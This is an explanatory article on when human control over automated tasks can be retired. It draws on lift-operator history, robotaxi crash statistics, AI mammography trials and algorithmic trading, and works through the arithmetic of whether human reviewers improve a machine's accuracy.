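# When and How to Retire Human Control Where AI Outperforms People

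## What does it mean to retire human control?

Retiring human control means ending the role of the person still in charge of an automated task. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, autopilots fly most of a long flight, software reads medical scans, and algorithms do much of the trading in shares. In some automated tasks, the machine makes fewer serious errors than the people who used to do the work, but law and custom often keep a person in charge. Regulators, courts, insurers and owners all influence when and how that person's role ends, and their approaches have varied by industry.

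A machine outperforms people when it does better than a specified group of people, on a specified outcome, under specified conditions. A driving system could cause fewer injuries per mile than the average motorist on dry city streets and still do worse than a professional driver in snow. A common unit of measurement for driverless taxis is the rider-only mile, which the car drives with no human driver in it. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it has approval to work, such as places, weather, patients or markets. A claim that holds inside that domain may be false outside it.

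### The lift operator

Human control has already been retired almost completely in the work of lift operators. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had vanished, mostly because demand fell, as it did for boarding-house keepers and telegraph operators. Lift operator was the only occupation that disappeared largely because of automation.

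Operators once drove lifts by hand, stopping them level with each floor and opening and closing the doors, and they sometimes made mistakes. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), an American public radio story, gives the usual account of how they were replaced. In this account, a driverless lift appeared in 1900, and passengers walked straight out to look for the operator. After New York's operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and the industry won the public over with advertisements, a soothing recorded voice and a big red stop button. People in the driverless-car business like this story, and Waymo's *Examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* lists lifts first.

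Miller (2026) reviewed the history in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* and found the story "not quite true". The first lift that could run itself came twenty-five years before the first office tower that used one, and the strike did not end that delay.

The engineering record supports Miller. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the architectural historian Lee Gray traces push-button lifts to patents of the 1880s and 1890s. Their inventors intended them for private houses and untrained users, and an early design with a button for every floor could serve only one passenger or party at a time. Henn's longer gap of fifty years begins at about this stage. Signal control, introduced in 1924, left the operator to work only the buttons and the doors. According to a history of the manufacturer, *Otis Elevator Company*, cars could now stop accurately from twice the speed that a person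 could manage, so the machine already outperformed the operator on that measure while the operator remained in the car.

The following year Otis engineers filed patents for three systems within four months, and Gray describes what each left for people to do. In the first, the operator pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. In the second, designed for department stores, the car stopped at every floor by itself while the operator ran the doors and announced the merchandise. The third had no operator, but passengers had to open and close the doors by hand. Gray suggests this may have been because powered doors seemed unsafe without an operator. Such lifts rarely went into busy buildings. The Otis engineer Stephen Nichols dates automatic doors to 1948, in a chronology quoted by The Health Care Blog. In 1950 the Atlantic Refining Company in Dallas opened what the Southeastern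 Architectural Archive (2011) identifies as the first new office building with self-service lifts.

So for much of the gap, automatic lifts were good enough for an apartment house but not for a crowded tower. Cost mattered too. An Otis speaker estimated in 1927 that running two lifts round the clock took four operators and about $4,000 a year. By the time Otis fitted its electronic system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, Time's *Goods & Services* reported that it cost only 2½ per cent more to install than operator-run cars. The Empire State Building, which converted late, planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, according to *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a 1963 news report reposted by the site Real Time 1960s. That implies a saving of roughly $6,000 per operator per year.

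The dates make the strike a poor explanation for the move to self-service lifts. It lasted six days and kept about 1.5 million people from work, according to *Our History* by 32BJ SEIU, the operators' own union, and it ended in a ten-year peace agreement. Five years later, the first office building with self-service lifts opened in Texas, while New York still had 35,000 operators. Some people also stayed away for reasons other than the lack of a lift. Parziale's thesis *Smashing Solidarity* (2021) stresses how firmly other workers respected the picket line.

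Public fear did slow the switch to automatic lifts, though probably less than is usually claimed. Otis was advertising push-button lifts as "safer and surer than human hands and heads" in 1926, and a 1953 patent application quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* called automatic lifts "substantially safer". Both claims came from people with a commercial interest in the lifts. In 1954 *The New Yorker*, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, reported that operators would keep running most of the new automatic lifts until landlords judged their tenants "brave enough" to press the buttons themselves.

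### Four things that can end

The lift operator's job combined four kinds of control, each of which can end separately. Human operation means a person performs the task, with or without advice from a machine. Human oversight means a machine performs it while a person watches, approves or reviews its decisions. Override is the power to stop the machine or replace its decision while it is working. Human fallback means people still have the skills and equipment to do the task if the machine is unavailable or withdrawn.

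In lifts, operation was automated first, one task at a time: speed, then levelling, then stopping at the right floor, then the doors. An attendant who remained in a car that could run itself was left mostly with oversight. Override passed to the passengers. The operatorless design of 1925 kept a safety switch on the passenger's panel, and in the talking lifts of the 1950s anyone could halt the car by pressing a red button. Henn calls that button the greatest calming device ever invented for a nervous rider. It also had a practical use, since a passenger could now be alone when something went wrong.

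People inside a stopped lift still need to get out, which is a good reason to keep a way for them to reach someone outside. In the 1950s, they had an alarm bell or a loudspeaker link to an engineer. According to a Las Vegas Review-Journal timeline of lift safety, the joint US and Canadian code of 2007 replaced the alarm button with an emergency phone button that calls someone trained to act.

Fallback in the strict sense largely disappeared from elevators. The operator's panel of early 1925 had a slow-speed switch, a switch for skipping floors and a handwheel for reversing the car. The passenger's panel had floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch, so even a veteran operator would have had little left to control. Over time, deskilling, the loss of a person's or a profession's ability through lack of practice or training, also leaves fewer people able to run a car by hand. A few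 still can. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes Lee Bowser, who runs a hand-operated 1926 Otis in Minneapolis three days a week.

Human control can also move to another place without ending. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, thought lifts without operators were impractical for busy offices. In 1950 he applied to patent a scheme in which operators sat at a console, watched each car by closed-circuit television, asked passengers for their floor and sent the car off. The operators would have left the cars but still controlled them.

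### From advice to prohibition

Between a person who does the job alone and a person whom the law forbids to do it lie many arrangements. In rough order of how little they leave to the person:

1. A person does the task with a machine's advice. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas.
2. A machine prepares the decision and a person must approve it. Software drafts a radiotherapy plan, and a doctor signs it before treatment starts.
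3. A machine does the task while a person watches throughout. An airliner cruises on autopilot with pilots at the controls.
4. A machine does the task and a person returns when called. Some cars drive themselves in slow motorway traffic and let the driver look away until a warning sounds.
5. A machine does the task with nobody following each decision, though somebody can stop it. A trading firm's algorithm sends orders faster than anyone could read them, and staff can cut it off.
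6. A machine acts and the person at the controls cannot overrule it. In normal operation the flight computers of an Airbus hold the aircraft short of a stall however hard the pilot pulls back.
7. A rule forbids the person to do the task. In the thickest fog, many airliners may land only on autopilot.

Tasks do not move up this ladder one rung at a time. The Airbus pilot still flies the aircraft by hand but has lost an override. The crew landing in fog is not allowed to operate the aircraft, but it watches the whole approach and can break it off. Landing and cruising also involve mandates, which are legal rules of two opposite kinds. Some require people to install, use or obey a machine, while others require a human to be present, and a single flight can be subject to both.

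The right rung also depends on the operating domain. In the 1920s, some owners bought "dual control" lifts, with a switch that let an operator run the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes and let passengers run it for the rest of the day. Automatic operation was approved only for light traffic. For the same reason, a question such as "should people still drive?" is too broad to answer without specifying the roads, the weather and which part of control is at stake.

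### What the person is there for

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". More than forty government policies in the United States require some human involvement or oversight. The professors complain that policymakers rarely state what the person is supposed to do, and that unless they do, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked. The paper lists nine possible roles.

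The most obvious purpose of human control is correction, which takes three forms. A person may catch plain errors. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse claimants of fraud with no human involvement, and an audit later found that 93 per cent of those findings were wrong. When a human reviewed the findings, 44 per cent were still wrong. A person may also fit a general answer to a particular case, as when a doctor knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion assumed in a risk calculation. Finally, a person may correct bias, as when someone checks matches from facial recognition software that errs more often on Black women than on white men.

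The more accurate a machine is, the weaker the case for having a human correct it. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, the reviewer's changes can easily make things worse. Reviewers also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. But human correction can still help when the machine is better on average. A risk model could be more accurate than doctors across ten thousand patients and still be wrong about the one who refuses transfusions, and an overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group.

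Accuracy matters less for the second role, resilience, in which a person takes over or shuts things down when the machine breaks. A low error rate in normal operation is weak evidence of what will happen in a breakdown. Software also carries the risk of correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time, whereas human drivers make many mistakes but seldom all make the same one at once.

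Human decision-makers also serve roles that matter to the people affected. Someone who loses a job or a parole hearing may want reasons, and some algorithms cannot provide any that a person could follow. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate to people the more AI took part in it, although the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what decided. A separate argument concerns dignity. In its strong form, a decision about a person's life is more humane simply because a human makes it, however accurate the alternative. In its weaker form, the human matters because they can hear the individual's side and allow a challenge. A well-run appeals process might provide some of this without a person in every decision.

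Accountability means having someone to carry liability or blame. Negligence law measures conduct against the standard of care expected of a reasonable person or professional, and a machine is neither. A more accurate system will have fewer accidents, but somebody must still answer for them. That person can be blamed for faults in the system. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, though a confusing new navigation system had played a large part, and then paid to install a modified version of that system across its destroyers.

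Humans can also fill four other roles. A "stand-in" serves as proof that something was done, or represents other people and human values. "Friction" slows automated decisions. A "warm body" preserves a job, which a better machine puts under more pressure. An "interface" connects the system to its users. A regulator may want any of these even if performance suffers somewhat, so proof that the machine performs better will not settle whether to retire human control.

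Lift operators filled several of these roles at once, and the industry had to find other ways to fill them. Otis offered a recorded voice that could announce each day's merchandise. The emergency line took over part of the resilience role. The need for security seems to have been more of a surprise. By 1963 some young women in New York would not board an empty automatic lift, and some newer buildings had put cameras in the cars for a doorman to watch. Elevator World reports that New York's transit authority more recently met protests when it planned to reassign two dozen operators from five of its deepest stations.

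### Three positions

Views on retiring human control fall roughly into three groups. The first would automate a task once a machine does it better, and the law professor Orly Lobel goes as far as supporting a legal duty to automate. The second would have the law keep a human in the work. Frank Pasquale, also a law professor, argues that machines supporting people give better service than either alone. The third would use prices and liability to make whoever runs a task pay for the harm it imposes on others (its external cost), and let them choose between a human and a machine. Crootof and colleagues take no collective position, partly because they "generally can't agree with each other".

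## How can it be shown that a machine outperforms the people it would replace?

To compare a machine with people, someone has to count how often each fails in a given amount of work. The largest body of such evidence comes from driverless taxis, nearly all of it from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 95 per cent.

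### Three crashes against fifty-eight

Very few events lie behind those rates. Waymo also gives the difference as 55 fewer crashes, and if 55 crashes amount to a 94.8 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3. The city figures yield the same total:

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
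| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.5 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | about 58 | 3 |

By chance, the count could have been one or six instead of three. The usual way to allow for this is to treat serious crashes as independent events arriving at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and to ask which averages could plausibly have produced three. A true average of 8.8 crashes over this distance would produce three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, and an average of 0.6 would produce three or more just as rarely. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent from 58.

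Even the bottom of that range is a large improvement. But the interval leaves out any uncertainty in the 58 itself, and the harder questions are about where that number comes from.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate by dividing the police-reported crashes in state records by official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Dense districts have more crashes, and taxis spend more of their time there, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drive there. It can't make a similar adjustment for time of day because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

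Police records also miss many crashes. By a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own. For crashes with any injury, Waymo therefore divides the human rate by 0.68, the share that is reported, which raises it by nearly half. That gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo, or 82 per cent fewer. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so it may slightly understate the human crash rate.

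The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human records unchanged and filtered the machines' records to make the two comparable. They started with 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported to the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police.

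Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68 per cent lower (interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Some narrower comparisons are still uncertain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

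The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's figure for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since the institute used the whole urbanised area and Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets where its taxis work. Waymo's cars do better than either benchmark, but because two defensible benchmarks differ fivefold, that finding is more reliable than any exact percentage for how much better they do.

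### Which people?

A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could be hurt, whereas a robotaxi is often empty. The car was empty in 31 of the institute's 64 Waymo crashes. Jang (2026) measured the effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crash reports from all American operators of automated driving systems (ADS). Above a severity threshold, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven ones. Excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so they explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

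Jang's gap concerns how bad a crash is once it happens, not how often cars crash. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 per cent, and empty cars can't account for that because, as Waymo points out, its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

A second objection is that the average driver is a low bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare machines with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive, but treat these as separate questions. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and adds that crash counts leave out incidents in which robotaxis block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses.

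The right comparison depends on whom the machine would replace. A city estimating how robotaxis will affect casualties can sensibly compare them with the average driver. But a robotaxi that displaces a sober professional in a new car is replacing someone safer than average, and a law against all human driving would remove the best drivers along with the worst. Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. It uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but only in simulation, because nobody records how many miles real people drive in that state. Insurance claims provide a partial answer, since Waymo's advantage shrinks by only about two percentage points when the comparison is limited to drivers of recent-model cars.

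For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who doubt the whole comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that the company controls what data it releases. Waymo answered that its crash and location data are public. The engineer Missy Cummings wants to know how much the cars rely on remote staff. If staff help the cars out of trouble, the crash rate reflects the software and staff together and doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

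Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that American rules require operators to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a meaningful crash rate for Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis.

### What a record without deaths would prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and even a spotless record can prove surprisingly little about rare events. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, and completes *n* trials without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that the record still allows is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

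(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

The rule also applies to miles, so it can be used to interpret the zeros in the table. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but their true average over that distance could be as high as 3, and human drivers would have had about 1.9. The 100 per cent reduction that Waymo shows for Atlanta is therefore compatible with its cars being worse than people there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 serious crashes, so zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are better than people there.

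In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale.

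Ten years later, in January 2026, Waymo had driven almost exactly that distance, about 127 million miles, but its cars had been in two fatal crashes. Zipper does not consider the cars directly responsible for either crash. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this rate was worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

Raifman's calculation counts deaths differently for people and robotaxis. When two human-driven cars collide and somebody dies, the national average counts one death against the miles of both cars. When a robotaxi and a human-driven car collide, his calculation counts the death against the robotaxi's miles alone. The institute's data allow a fairer comparison because they count each vehicle in a fatal crash. They show 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion human-driven miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that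 rate, people would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's two crashes make it look worse than people against the national average and better against the institute's data, but both benchmarks fall well within the interval for two crashes (0.2 to 7.2).

Waymo's current mileage is also too low to show whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo has had none since January, keeping its total at two, the upper limit on its expected number would be 7.2, still above the human figure. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that it would need around 2 billion.

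For now, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Speeding, drink-driving and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and the software is designed to avoid all three. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company's simulation of its own product. Data on serious injuries are better evidence, provided that serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal with robotaxis as with human drivers. Liu suspects that they may be more likely to be fatal with robotaxis, because passengers in the back of a taxi tend not to wear seat belts.

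### Letting chance choose the comparison group

Road studies must adjust for every difference between how taxis and commuters drive. A randomised trial avoids most of this adjustment by assigning the machine at random. The two groups should then be similar in all other respects, including those nobody thought to measure.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores went to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that scan readings fell by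 44 per cent. The confidence interval for the increase in detection runs from 9 to 51 per cent.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't automatically good. A better test is how many cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, after a scan that looked clear. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. False alarms were equally common in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

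MASAI compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial supports removing the second reader from most scans but gives no direct evidence about removing the first.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to answering that question. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system all read the scans of the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. They didn't need to randomise, because each woman served as her own comparison. Of the women who turned out to have cancer, the AI alone picked out 246 and the two radiologists together picked out 250. That ratio of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04) met the study's standard for "no worse". One radiologist plus the AI picked out 261.

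But even here, people filtered out the AI's false alarms. Whenever any reader flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The count also leaves out cancers that all three readers missed.

Results from one hospital may not carry over to another. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading by itself, covering 1.2 million examinations. On average, the software had a 0.89 probability of ranking a scan with cancer above one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a new screening programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme should first test the software on its own patients, and that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader but not as a replacement.

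A machine can also win approval without being shown to outperform people. Sánchez describes an American trial of software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking its work. In 900 patients, it caught 87 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 91 per cent of healthy people, which met targets agreed with the regulator. The trial shows that the software is good enough for a particular purpose, but not whether it outperforms eye doctors.

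### When "better" has several meanings

Doctors and road-safety researchers at least agree on what a failure is, but in securities trading "better" could mean several things. It could mean a narrower spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell, which is a cost of trading. It could also mean prices that reflect news faster and more accurately, or a market that keeps working under stress. A change that improves one of these can harm another.

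*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, tested the first two using a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange began to publish its price quotes automatically, a few groups of shares at a time. The change saved seconds or less, which made a large difference to algorithms but hardly any to people, so the paper could compare shares that had switched with shares still waiting. Comparing shares that algorithms trade heavily with shares they leave alone would have been misleading, because algorithms may trade more in shares that are already cheap to trade.

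For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. The study found no clear effect for small companies. Its data came from a period of generally rising prices, and it left open whether algorithms would help as much in a turbulent market. Stability is the hardest of the three to measure because market failures, like road deaths, are rare. A market might have narrower spreads on every ordinary day and still fail when everybody wants to sell at once.

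### The version and the operating domain

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many releases of its software, so the combined safety record may not match that of the release a passenger rides in. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could suddenly make a car with a good record less safe. Waymo pools data across releases because smaller samples give weaker conclusions, and it relies on separate tests before each release.

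If the mileage count restarted with each new version, the rule of three implies that a version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's mileage at the end of 2025 for four of the five areas, which implies that the fleet has since added about 15 million miles a month there. A new version with no serious-injury crashes could therefore pass the test in about a month. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles, or nine months, and another version would probably be out by then.

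The roads that the cars may use change as well. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,791 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. As an immediate remedy, Waymo shrank the operating domain the same day by barring its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

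TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that, despite the restriction, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May, and that Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, after floodwater swept a Waymo car into a creek. In November the company recalled its whole fleet again, by then 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

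People drive into floods too, but every car in Waymo's fleet had the same flaw on the same day. Average crash rates are poor at revealing such correlated failures. The flooded cars in these reports were empty, so they added nothing to the injury figures. If one storm had instead caused thirty serious crashes in a night, Waymo's total would have risen from 3 to 33, well below the 58 expected of human drivers. A regulator looking only at the average would still have concluded that the cars outperform people.

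The Poisson calculation behind the intervals given earlier assumes that crashes are independent. If shared flaws can cause crashes in clusters, the true uncertainty is wider than 85 to 99 per cent, and no one can say by how much until a cluster has happened.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering more evidence takes time, and people go on crashing in the meantime. Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled the effect of this delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer, under different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, often hundreds of thousands over the decades. Waymo cites the study as a reason not to wait for perfection.

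About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In a simplified calculation, if driverless cars did a fifth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they would save about 800 lives a year, so waiting five years to introduce them would mean about 4,000 more deaths. As long as the early cars improved as fast on the road as they would have in testing, waiting would not save lives later to make up for those deaths.

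That condition can be challenged, because an early disaster could set the technology back. In the same sum, a fleet that is 90 per cent safer saves 7,200 lives a year, so a scandal that delayed it by one year would lose more lives than five years of early deployment had saved. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and close driverless programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

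A 10 per cent threshold is also hard to apply, because hardly anyone could tell when a car had reached it. To detect a 10 per cent fall in fatal crashes reliably, a study would need to cover the distance over which people have about 750 fatal crashes, which at the institute's rate is more than 30 billion miles. Injury crashes are common enough to need only about 200 million miles, but the human benchmark is uncertain by far more than 10 per cent, as San Francisco shows. A regulator applying the threshold may well approve some cars that are slightly worse than human drivers.

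Deaths per mile may also be the wrong measure. Koopman argues for counting deaths per head of population, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis could lead people to travel more. This objection is weak at Waymo's current injury rate, since its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before injury crashes rose, but it would be strong against a car that was only 10 per cent safer. Zipper adds that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. If he is right, a choice between driverless cars now and driverless cars later leaves out the best options.

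Waymo's injury results in its present cities are around or beyond the model's 75 per cent threshold, so waiting for a better average would gain little there. The dilemma that Kalra and Groves modelled is more pressing for a company that is entering a new city or keeps its mileage private, because outsiders cannot tell whether its cars are 10 per cent better than people or 10 per cent worse.

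## Does a human who checks the machine improve the result?

An organisation with a machine that is more accurate than people can still have a person check its output. The reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes, but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Whether review is worth having depends largely on which happens more often.

### Errors caught and answers spoiled

Suppose the machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *s* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is then

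*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that the errors caught must outnumber the correct answers spoiled.

Suppose a machine errs in 2 per cent of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of its errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors, and the reviewer corrects 60 of them. But the reviewer also spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so the total rises to 238 errors, or 2.38 per cent. The reviewer adds more errors than they remove, despite the low rate of wrong changes, because the machine produces 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

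| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 2.38% |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.78% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.89% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 1% | 1.14% |

The reviewer in the example fixes as many errors as they introduce when the machine's error rate is about 3.2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, the reviewer increases errors more than fivefold. A reviewer who helped when the machine was mediocre can therefore do harm once it improves, even if their own performance doesn't change.

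Errors also differ in severity. In the 2 per cent example, review still reduces total harm if the errors it catches are on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as those it introduces. A missed tumour is probably worse than a needless recall for a second scan by more than that margin. Review can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors, if the reviewer mostly catches trivial slips and occasionally introduces a serious mistake.

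When there are only two possible answers and all errors matter equally, a reviewer improves the result only if more than half of their changes are right. In the example, 60 of the 158 changes are right.

### Judges, radiologists and doctors

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges in one American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The decisions date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The judges saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation for each defendant, and could override it. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Nobody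 can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so these results depend on statistical estimates of those outcomes.

Experiments can avoid that problem by using tasks with known answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

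That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One team found both results using the same experimental set-up. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people scored 55 per cent and people with the AI scored 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI scored 73 per cent, people scored 81 per cent and the combination scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review is least useful in the tasks where machines outperform people, which are the tasks where retiring human control is worth considering.

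Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. These results warrant caution because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments, and using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline somewhat exaggerates the loss. Still, the two analyses share almost no papers and found effects in the same direction.

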